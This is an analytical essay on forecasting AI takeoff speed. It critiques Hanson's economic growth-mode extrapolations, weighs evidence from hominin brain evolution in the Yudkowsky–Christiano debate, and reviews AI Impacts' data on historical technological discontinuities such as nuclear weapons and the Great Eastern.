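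The step of 150 also depends on choosing brain size as the measure. Measured by relative brain size, hunting would be about 220 times faster than its predecessor, and by body mass about 310 times. Typical animal size would give no usable step, because the typical animal has hardly grown at all, as Hanson noted in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a 2004 essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. The essay extends the series back to the expansion of the universe, in which the distance between galaxies is due to double every ten billion years, about 300 times slower than brain growth. But Hanson leaves out the billions of years of life before animals, because not enough is known about its growth rates. If the series can include the expansion of the universe but skip most of the history of life, there is a great deal of room to choose steps of similar size.

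### From the modes to a forecast

The basic forecast is that if the economy doubles every 15 years and the next mode is a hundred times faster, the new doubling time would be 15 × 365 / 100, or about 55 days. Output would then grow about a hundredfold in a year.

Eight doublings at 55 days each take about 14 months. If the same step then repeats, the next mode would double every 13 hours and finish its eight doublings in under five days. Even an endless series of such modes would take less than 15 months in total, so a chain of exponentials can reach infinity in finite time, as Roodman's single curve does. Hanson expects physical limits to interrupt the series, probably within a few decades of the next transition.

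His published forecasts have varied more than the basic calculation suggests:

| Date | New doubling time | When it should begin |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within a century |
| December 2000 | Days, not years | Within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 | A week to a month | By around 2075, or already overdue |

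The first forecast comes from Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list. It put the next doubling time at anything up to four years. That upper end probably came from the curve with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson couldn't interpret. Going from 58 years to 15 is only a fourfold step, and another such step would give four years. The alternative formula removes the 58-year curve, and with it every small step in the series. It also lowers the starting point from 15 years to 6.3. Together, these changes shortened the forecast to about two weeks.

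The forecast was already in weeks in March 2000, when Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, summarised a version with only the three economic modes, so adding brains did not cause the change. Hanson added brains in the summary he posted in April, along with the new prehistoric population estimates. In the final version, from December 2000, he gives the shortest doubling time but says the evidence only "weakly suggests" it.

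The 2008 range appeared in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson wrote for a general audience. He says in it that growth would speed up 60-fold to 250-fold from a doubling time of 15 years, and that the economy would then double in a week to a month. Those numbers don't match, because dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives 91 and 22 days. Starting from 6.3 years gives 38 and 9 days, so he seems to have combined the observed step into industry with the much faster growth that industry had not yet reached. The published article also says that he expects such a transition, while the draft, according to Hanson, said only that one "may follow".

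#### The date

Timing is harder to forecast than speed. One method assumes that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount. If industry had ended after as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published the paper. The only later date, 2072, comes from the 16 doublings of brain size, the part of the series with the weakest connection to economics. The 2008 article's "around 2075" comes from the same comparison.

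Another method counts doublings only from when a mode starts to dominate. In Hanson's preferred fit, industry starts to dominate in 2020, so eight or nine doublings of 6.3 years each would end in 2067 or 2075. If output keeps doubling about every 25 years, as it does now, the same number of doublings would end after 2200.

Hanson's scenario for the transition leaves little time to react. In the 2004 essay, he supposes that the next change is as gradual as the shift to industry and that growth is 6 percent in 2040. In 2041, an economist would see only an ordinary fluctuation in the growth figures. Growth might then be 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046.

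### Two or three transitions

Hanson calls his result a "remarkably precise estimate" because the three steps in the table are so similar. But three similar steps are weak evidence that a fourth will resemble them. If the steps are independent draws from one lognormal distribution, a 95 percent prediction interval for the next step runs from about 40 to 760 times faster, or a doubling time of eight weeks down to three days.

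Without the brain series there are only two steps, and the same interval runs from about half the present speed to 70,000 times it. The economic record alone is therefore compatible with almost any change in speed, including a slowdown. The apparent precision depends on the brain series and on the assumption that all the steps come from one distribution.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because Hanson chose the modes after seeing the data and judged the number of curves partly by whether the fit looked good. With four curves in the sum, the economic steps are about 270, 15 and 4, so the accelerations seem to be shrinking rather than repeating. The two fits match the same 54 points about equally well, so a forecaster who preferred the sum could reasonably expect the next step to be small.

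### What the method would have forecast in the past

A forecaster in 1700 with Hanson's data up to that year, including the brain series, would have seen farming output doubling every 909 years. The two known transitions had sped up growth by factors of 150 and 250, so the forecaster would have expected output in the next mode to double every four to six years. Farming had gone through 7.2 doublings. If it lasted for 8.9 doublings, as hunting had, the next mode would begin around the year 3200. If it lasted for as many doublings as brain growth had, the next mode would begin some 6,500 years after that.

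This forecaster would have been right that a far faster growth mode was possible, which almost nobody in 1700 believed. But the predicted date would have been about 1,500 years too late, since the Industrial Revolution began within a century. The predicted growth would also have been too fast, because world output has taken 15 years or more to double for most of the time since then, several times longer than forecast.

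Hanson tested the method himself, using only data up to 1900. The sum of four curves implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred formula implied only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. However, industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so this tests whether the curves can follow a transition that has started, not whether they can foresee one.

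World output has grown more slowly since publication than Hanson's preferred fit implies. The fit puts growth at about 5 percent a year in 2000, rising to 5.5 percent by 2020, so output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled in Roodman's figures. The simple sum, with its 15-year doubling time, implies about 2.4-fold growth, which is also too high.

This miss affects the forecast directly, because the doubling times in weeks are extrapolated from 6.3 years. If the industrial mode doubles output every 25 years instead, it is about 36 times faster than farming. Another 36-fold speedup would give a doubling time of about eight months, which is far faster than industrial growth but much slower than a doubling every two weeks.

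### What caused the jumps?

The fit doesn't show what started any of the modes. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky asks why the transitions happened, why they were similar, and whether the same causes still operate. Hanson admits in *The Growth Groove Game* that nobody knows, but he offers some guesses. Hunters may have gained new mental abilities for passing on behaviour through culture instead of genes. Farmers could spread improvements by sharing better seeds and animals. Industry may have grown out of networks of experts, first in agriculture and then elsewhere.

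The last guess has weak support. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If a new mode starts as a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate, science is a plausible candidate for the start of industry. By the same reasoning, the next mode might start with something that already doubles every few weeks today. The closest example Hanson could offer in 2000 was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years.

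Hanson also suggests that a mode may need a minimum scale. *Growth Mode Jump Example* describes a model in which groups of people keep complex skills only if they are dense enough to copy one another. Isolated groups gradually lose those skills. This could explain why art and advanced tools appeared at different times in different places. But he notes that the human population did not clearly grow faster until farming, tens of thousands of years later, so the example illustrates how a threshold could work without linking one to any jump in the growth data.

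The case for AI as the next cause comes from a separate argument about labour. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so cheaper energy or manufacturing could not speed up the whole economy by much, while machines that replace people could. They could also multiply far faster than human workers. This is an inside view, and another of Hanson's inside views pointed to a later date. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used the supply and demand for investment to place a shift to fast growth about 150 years away. Finney asked how Hanson could doubt that any single technology would quickly produce such a shift, yet forecast that machine minds would.

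### A later check

Hanson later compared his model with archaeology in *Testing My Growth Model*. He reasons that if hunting was a single mode, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, although many archaeologists had believed there was one. Growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. In support, he cites evidence that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later sites.

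The finds do count against a sudden revolution, but they concern tools and settlements, and are weak evidence of how fast population or output grew. A single smoothly accelerating curve would fit them just as well. The prediction also differs from the 2000 fit, in which the change to farming is sharp and growth does not reach twice the hunting rate until about 7900 BC. Hanson gets the earlier start by assuming that the change to farming was as gradual as the change to industry. In *Growth Mode Jump Example*, he treats the appearance of modern behaviour as a jump to a new mode, so it is unclear what archaeological finding would have counted against the model.

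### Is a weak base rate better than none?

Hanson argues that past transitions are useful despite the small sample because they are among the few concrete guides available. In the 2008 article, he writes that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns that exist. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, takes a similar view in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

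A rough calculation shows how uncertain such a guess is. By Hanson's count, output doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten under industry up to 2008, and it has doubled almost once more since. That makes two transitions in about 27 doublings, or about a 7 percent chance per doubling if the chance is constant. At today's pace, output would double three more times by about 2100, which gives a 20 percent chance of a new mode by then. Because this estimate rests on only two transitions, its 95 percent interval runs from 3 to 55 percent.

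That range is wide, but it excludes some confident opinions. A century of steady growth doesn't justify putting the chance at one in a thousand without a reason to think the earlier jumps are irrelevant. Near certainty about a new mode would require evidence from outside this record. Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks deserves less weight than the possibility of a jump of any size, because it also requires the next jump to be as large as the previous ones.

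## Brain size and the evolution of human intelligence

Human brains stayed much the same while world output grew to its present size, so economic records cannot show what happens when the minds behind the growth improve. The fossil record covers a period when minds did improve. Over about three and a half million years, brains in the human lineage more than tripled in volume, and one of the resulting species eventually built nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky uses this history as evidence that improving a mind does not get drastically harder on the way from ape to human. Critics reply that most human power came from something other than better brains, or that evolution produced a jump by chance that deliberate engineering might not repeat.

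### The fossil record

The table gives average brain volumes for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiled the volumes, mostly from earlier measurements.

| Species | Approximate dates (years ago) | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
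| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.6 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Asia) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

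A chimpanzee's brain averages 405 ml. The brains of living people are 3.3 times as large, and those of Ice Age people were 3.7 times as large, both slightly below the usual figure of four times. From *A. afarensis* to the Ice Age, brain volume doubled roughly every two million years. This was about 17 times faster than the growth of the largest animal brains, which Hanson used as the first step in his series.

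Researchers disagree about whether brain size increased gradually. Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases came with new species. In eastern Africa, they see no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, and then a leap when *H. heidelbergensis* arrives. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) grouped fossils into 100,000-year intervals and found growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again after 700,000 years ago, with little change before the first period or between the two.

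Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) instead found, in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, that brains grew within species, and grew faster in later ones. They studied 285 specimens, separating change over time within each species from differences between species and accounting for body mass. Because the dates, body masses and family tree are all uncertain, they ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with its own tree. Differences in brain size between species followed body mass, and the number of times a lineage had split did not help to predict brain size.

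Some of the disagreement is about how to divide the fossils into species. The Ngandong skulls from Java average 1,148 ml, against 917 ml for much older skulls from Sangiran on the same island. If both belong to *H. erectus*, brains grew within that species. But Tattersall and colleagues think the Ngandong people may have been a separate species, in which case the same skulls suggest a jump. Püschel and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they tested alternative classifications instead of relying on one. Even Gingerich's first burst of growth lasted half a million years, so a "jump" in this record is far slower than any change in recorded history.

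### Size, neurons and ability

According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and only that number is remarkable. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

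Neither brain volume nor total neuron count works as a general measure of intelligence. An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has about three times as many neurons (257 billion). But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which leaves only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The elephant's specialised senses and movements may explain this concentration.

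Steps of equal size can also have very different results. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that neuron numbers roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships.

### Why growing brains suggest rising returns

Yudkowsky's argument depends on what a brain costs. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, so three times the neurons need roughly three times the energy. The argument then goes as follows:

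1. An animal can use energy in its brain or elsewhere, for example in its immune system. If an extra unit did more for survival and reproduction in one organ than in another, natural selection would favour animals that moved energy there. In the long run, an extra unit should be worth about the same everywhere.
2. Suppose a mutation reorganises the brain so that it does the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20.
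3. If more thinking would bring little benefit, or more neurons would add little thinking, selection should now favour a smaller brain.
4. Hominin brains grew instead, so improvements in organisation must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

More efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting, because each unit of electricity produces more light. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

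In *New report*, a short summary of his paper, Yudkowsky stresses that brain growth is evidence about fitness and does not directly measure how intelligence scales with size. Most of the difference between a human and an *Australopithecus* was probably in how the brain worked. If enlarging the older brain had been enough, he argues, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. For a larger brain to lead to more offspring, it also has to improve thinking, and better thinking has to result in more children. That second step doesn't always hold, since the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's standard example of extreme intelligence, had only one child.

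Yudkowsky therefore concludes from the fossils that the step from *Australopithecus* to humans did not need a hundredfold larger brain on top of millions of years of improved organisation. This counts against theories in which each equal gain in ability requires multiplying computing power. It doesn't give a rate at which an AI would improve if its developers gave it more hardware.

Even the claim about rising returns may have a gap. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brains expand because their size is genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that develop late. If that is what happened, the increase in brain size alone does not show that larger brains were a net advantage. However, the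 correlation appears in the model only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what looks like cumulative culture, so mental ability is still part of the explanation.

The recent decrease in brain size is a more direct problem for the argument that returns were rising. Living humans have brains about 11 percent smaller than those in the Ice Age sample. Tattersall and colleagues think that symbolic thought and language let the brain do more with less tissue, so the extra volume became a burden. Under step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument, better organisation followed by shrinkage suggests that additional brain tissue had become less valuable. He allows that returns may have levelled off recently. The argument for rising returns then applies to most of hominin history but not its end, when nearly all technology appeared.

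### Did later gains take longer?

The fossils don't show that later improvements in intelligence took longer to evolve, as they should have if improvements had become steadily harder to find. By the table's rough dates, average brain volume rose 85 percent from *A. afarensis* to *H. ergaster* in about 1.9 million years, and another 82 percent from *H. ergaster* to Ice Age humans in about 1.6 million. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison for ability, from *Australopithecus* to *H. erectus* and from there to *H. sapiens*, and judges that the second interval was far less than ten times as long as the first.

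But years may be the wrong measure of how much selection took place. As hominins came to compete more by outwitting one another, selection on brains probably intensified, so later periods could contain far more selection than earlier periods of the same length. Gains per unit of selection could then have fallen while gains per year held steady.

Yudkowsky answers with a calculation from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone. In a population of *N*, this takes about 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations. For a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. For an advantage of 0.03 percent, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the time rises to over two million years, longer than the period since *H. ergaster*. If returns had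 fallen that far, brains would hardly have evolved.

This rules out a collapse in returns, but not a decline. A mutation with an advantage of 0.5 percent, a sixth of the original figure, still spreads in about 130,000 years. The calculation also gives a minimum only for each mutation's reproductive advantage, and Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection can inflate that advantage. If everyone prefers the cleverest mate, a tiny mental improvement leads to many more children, but an AI working on a scientific problem would not get a similarly large benefit from it.

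Accelerating growth in brain size doesn't settle the matter either, because it could result from rising returns or from constant returns with stronger selection. Püschel and colleagues and *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* both favour a model in which hominin brain size, relative to body size, increased at an accelerating rate. Püschel and colleagues suggest a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language, which would involve both rising returns and stronger selection.

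Yudkowsky adds that better brains did not improve natural selection itself, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would apply its improved abilities to further redesign. A process that gave evolution steady gains could therefore give the AI accelerating ones. He also expects engineers to avoid many of evolution's obstacles because they can plan ahead. Evolution, for example, has rarely produced a freely rotating wheel because the intermediate forms are hard to reach. If engineers needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *H. erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *H. sapiens*.

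That expectation assumes that AI passes through stages like those of animal evolution. But programs beat the best human chess players long before they could hold a conversation, so there may never be an AI "at the level of *H. erectus*" from which to measure the remaining distance.

### Only successful planets have observers

Any argument from human evolution has a selection problem. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the intelligent beings there would find that it had evolved on theirs. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weak evidence about how hard the whole path was.

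Yudkowsky uses an example about lockpickers to explain what can still be learned. Each has five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average. Nearly all of them fail. The few who succeed spend no longer, on average, on a lock with an average time of a hundred hours than on one with an average time of ten.

Suppose a lockpicker has to open two locks. Lock A is equally likely to open at any time up to 200 hours, and lock B at any time up to 20. The chance of opening in a particular six-minute interval is 1 in 2,000 for A and 1 in 200 for B. The chance of spending about 90 minutes on A and 30 on B is therefore 1 in 400,000, and so is the chance of spending about 30 minutes on A and 90 on B. Among lockpickers who open both within two hours, A therefore looks no harder than B, although it is ten times harder.

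Very hard steps in evolution should be spread over Earth's history at roughly equal intervals on average. The origin of life or of complex cells could have been such a step. The evolution of humans from a chimpanzee-like ancestor probably was not, because it took only about seven million years out of roughly four billion. If there were five hard steps, the chance that a given one would take so small a share of the time is about 1 percent. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce apes, but the step from apes to humans was probably about as easy as its speed suggests.

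This reasoning follows work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom and an earlier result by Hanson. It depends on disputed assumptions about what observers can infer from their own existence, and the sample is still a single lineage. Yudkowsky himself thinks observer selection offers little detailed guidance about an intelligence explosion.

### How much was culture?

People share what they learn, which is the best reason to doubt that human power measures the value of better brains. A single human in the wild is not much more formidable than a chimpanzee, but billions of humans who can talk, read and trade have nuclear weapons. If population size and language explain more of this difference, better individual brains explain less of it.

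In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees partly to the fact that early humans' brain improvements could not spread to chimpanzees, because the two species did not exchange genes. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication, which has limited how far the first group to have one can get ahead. Hanson asks why one AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs in the same way. Yudkowsky replies that even if they did, people could not install an improved cortex the way they adopt a new tool. This exchange is mostly about who would benefit from an intelligence explosion, since one shared among many AIs could still be very fast.

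A different version of the objection is about whether such gains can recur. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, humans have crossed it, and a still better brain cannot cross it again. Yudkowsky sets out this case at length and gives three answers:

- Culture needs the right brain. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly to one another would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.
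- Humans may be only just over the threshold. They learn slowly through speech, while AIs could copy a trained mind thousands of times and pass on complete skills.
- The printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, long after people had begun to accumulate knowledge.

He admits that the second answer is uncertain, since going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. The third answer supports his critics' view as much as his own. Brains did not noticeably improve between the first printed books and the steam engine, so the gains in that period came from better communication among minds of the same kind.

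Unlike early humans, language models also get much of the benefit of culture from the beginning, because they learn from text that people have accumulated over thousands of years. For this reason, Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy that AI training will produce fast learners as natural selection slowly did. Language models could still accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, but they won't repeat the step from having no culture to having one.

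Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that a species as young as humans has already passed every important threshold. This is a reasonable judgement about minds in general, but he says that one-time gains of this sort "seem hard to falsify or confirm by staring at raw growth records".

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano grants that chimpanzees and humans are an awkward case for anyone who expects gradual progress. He replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the changing selection pressures argument. Chimpanzees have little use for science or engineering, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unselected for a long time. Once such changes helped with survival, ability rose quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find the simple improvements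 early.

The Astral Codex Ten essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have done so earlier because the gain was so large.

Yudkowsky answers that humans were not selected for technology either. Selection for making handaxes and outwitting rivals happened to produce brains that could also design nuclear plants. A fairly small genetic change therefore opened up a huge range of abilities, which is a fact about how minds can work, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. AI developers might find a similar change, with no guarantee of finding weaker versions first.

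Both points can be right. Christiano has a good reason not to expect the same jump from the same cause, and the essay concludes that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. But developers also optimise for stand-ins. They have trained language models largely to predict text, and perplexity measures how well a model does so. A commenter on the published discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an older trend in perplexity. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that nobody could have predicted from that trend when the models would become useful. Christiano says he is also willing to forecast gradual change in revenue and jobs, which would test his view better than perplexity does.

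The essay also tries putting evolution and AI research on one timescale. If the 500 million years since animals diversified correspond to the decades since AI research began in the 1950s, the seven million years from ape to human correspond to about one year. The essay rightly calls this comparison forced, since nothing suggests that the two processes run at proportional speeds.

### A forecast from before humans

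A forecaster in the time of *A. afarensis* would have got even brain size wrong. Extrapolating the growth since *Sahelanthropus* to the present gives about 540 ml, well under half the true figure. A forecaster when *H. heidelbergensis* was the newest species would have done much better. An exponential curve through the averages for *A. afarensis* and *H. heidelbergensis* gives between 1,390 and 1,500 ml for the late Ice Age, depending on the date used for the second average. The actual figure was 1,499 ml.

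This second forecaster would still not have foreseen what followed. Australopiths had made stone tools without any increase in brain size. Handaxes first appeared in the time of *H. ergaster*, which had nearly twice the brain volume, and then changed little for most of a million years. *H. heidelbergensis* added throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters. From that record, the forecaster might reasonably have expected another 20 percent of brain volume to bring modest improvements, such as better spears. Instead, world output has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE in Roodman's series, even though brains are smaller now than they were in the Ice Age.

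Yudkowsky makes a similar point in an imaginary dialogue set before humans had built much. A sceptic argues that brains cannot make complex machinery because they have no ribosomes, the structures cells use to build proteins. A believer guesses that a billion years later, brains might be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Even that guess is far too cautious. But Yudkowsky knew the outcome when he wrote both parts, and a believer who went by brain size alone would have expected elephants or whales to build the machines, not humans.

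A more accurate brain-size curve would not have helped a forecaster predict human technology, because the relationship between the two kept changing. Language let each generation start from what the last had learned. Farming supported specialists and writing preserved their discoveries, and neither required a larger brain. To foresee this, the forecaster would have had to understand what language could do before any species had it.

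## How often past technologies jumped ahead of their trends

World output and brain size each have a single history with a few changes in it, but there are histories of many individual technologies, so researchers can count how often one suddenly jumped ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) counted these jumps to help judge whether AI is likely to make one on its way to human-level ability.

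### Counting the jumps

The researchers started with inventions that they or others suspected of causing a jump, such as the cotton gin and penicillin. For each, they looked for a metric with historical data, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. They then extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured how many years ahead of the trend each new data point was. The years since the previous data point don't count towards the jump, so 100 years' worth of progress made in 5 years is a jump of 95 years.

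Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps occurred in sparse or noisy data, where it was unclear how the earlier trend would have continued. The researchers therefore judged case by case whether a jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation, and called it robust if so. Twelve trends had a robust jump of more than a hundred years. Ten events produced all of them:

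| Event | Year | Metric | Jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship tonnage | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
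| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

### What the base rate is worth

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 percent. The researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps, so AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump. The trends also overlap. Three measure speed across the Atlantic, and they supplied four of the ten events.

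The rate also depends on whether jumps are measured per year or as a share of progress. The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which would mean a 2 percent chance over the next twenty years. But such jumps made up 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. The yearly rate is low partly because many of the records include centuries in which little happened, so it is a poor guide to a fast-moving field.

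Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to detect in fast-moving fields. In a metric that doubles every 500 years, a tenfold improvement is a jump of nearly 1,700 years. In one that doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon did, the same improvement is a jump of less than two years and would not appear in the study. The two AI trends that AI Impacts examined, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years, but a fast trend would need a very large improvement to produce one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a real discontinuity over earlier Go programs.

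### The first nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons made the largest robust jump in the study. The power of an explosive is usually measured as its energy per kilogram relative to TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this measure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The earlier rise was two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 took about 11 more, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the dates of particular explosives and estimates about 7,000 years.

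The exact number means little because it depends on the curve chosen. A straight line through the same rounded figures rises by 1.5 every thousand years, so it would take three million years to reach 4,500. But the bomb is far outside the trend on any reasonable curve. AI Impacts attributes this mainly to physics, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones.

Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in cost. A nuclear bomb at the end of the Second World War cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make (in 2014 dollars), or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project included. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, and it favours TNT, because the nuclear figures cover whole weapons and the TNT figure covers only the explosive. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares costs per death instead. By that measure, nuclear weapons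 were about as expensive as firebombing during the war and roughly ten times cheaper by 1950.

People usually start building a technology when it is barely worth the money, and improve it from there. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that there were no weak, unprofitable nuclear bombs because the weapons were already worth building by the time physicists realised they were possible.

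### The *Great Eastern*

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the ship *Great Eastern* without any new physics. When it launched in 1858, it had a capacity of about 23,000 tons, while the largest existing ships held about 4,000. Long-run data exist only for the Royal Navy's largest warships, and the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of their exponential trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019).

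Iron hulls had made much larger ships possible, but the Great Eastern lost money. Its voyage to America brought in $120,000, when the owners had expected $700,000. AI Impacts attributes the ship's size to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions. A forecaster who follows only the technology cannot predict a jump in size like this, because it can happen whenever someone is willing to overspend.

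The size of the jump depends heavily on the metric. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends* measures length instead of tonnage and finds a jump of only about 40 years. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as earlier ships, but a ship 1.8 times as long, wide and tall has almost six times the volume. The size of the jump also depends on the curve fitted to the data. The navy's tonnage figures fit a hyperbola that reaches infinity around 1869. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 years early, the maximum possible for a ship launched in 1858. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, and the *Great Eastern* held the record for length until 1899.

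Explosives, by contrast, kept improving quickly after their jump. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1960 the best ones were 5 million times as powerful as TNT, which works out to a doubling every year and a half since 1945. Explosives therefore had a sharp change in growth rate as well as a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, though the *Great Eastern* is a warning against relying on it.

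### Does a slightly worse version come first?

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects few jumps because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build. Suppose a machine worth $10 billion a year becomes possible in 2030. A cruder machine worth $3 billion a year was probably possible a year or two earlier, and someone had a good reason to build it. The 2030 machine then improves on the crude one, and the world has had some warning. Christiano thinks history mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

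This argument applies to what people are willing to pay for, and need not hold for every metric. The AI Impacts data fit that reading fairly well. Sixteen of the trends measured a feature that was not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of these had a jump of more than a hundred years. None of the six trends that measured roughly what a product was for had such a jump. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and find many small ones. But with only six trends, finding no jumps is still compatible with a true rate of almost 40 percent.

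Yudkowsky replies that the slightly worse version of a technology may be nearly useless. He argues that the Wright brothers built the first plane that flew, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that had failed. He also argues that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. A technology's inputs can improve smoothly while its effect stays close to zero, until the inputs cross some threshold.

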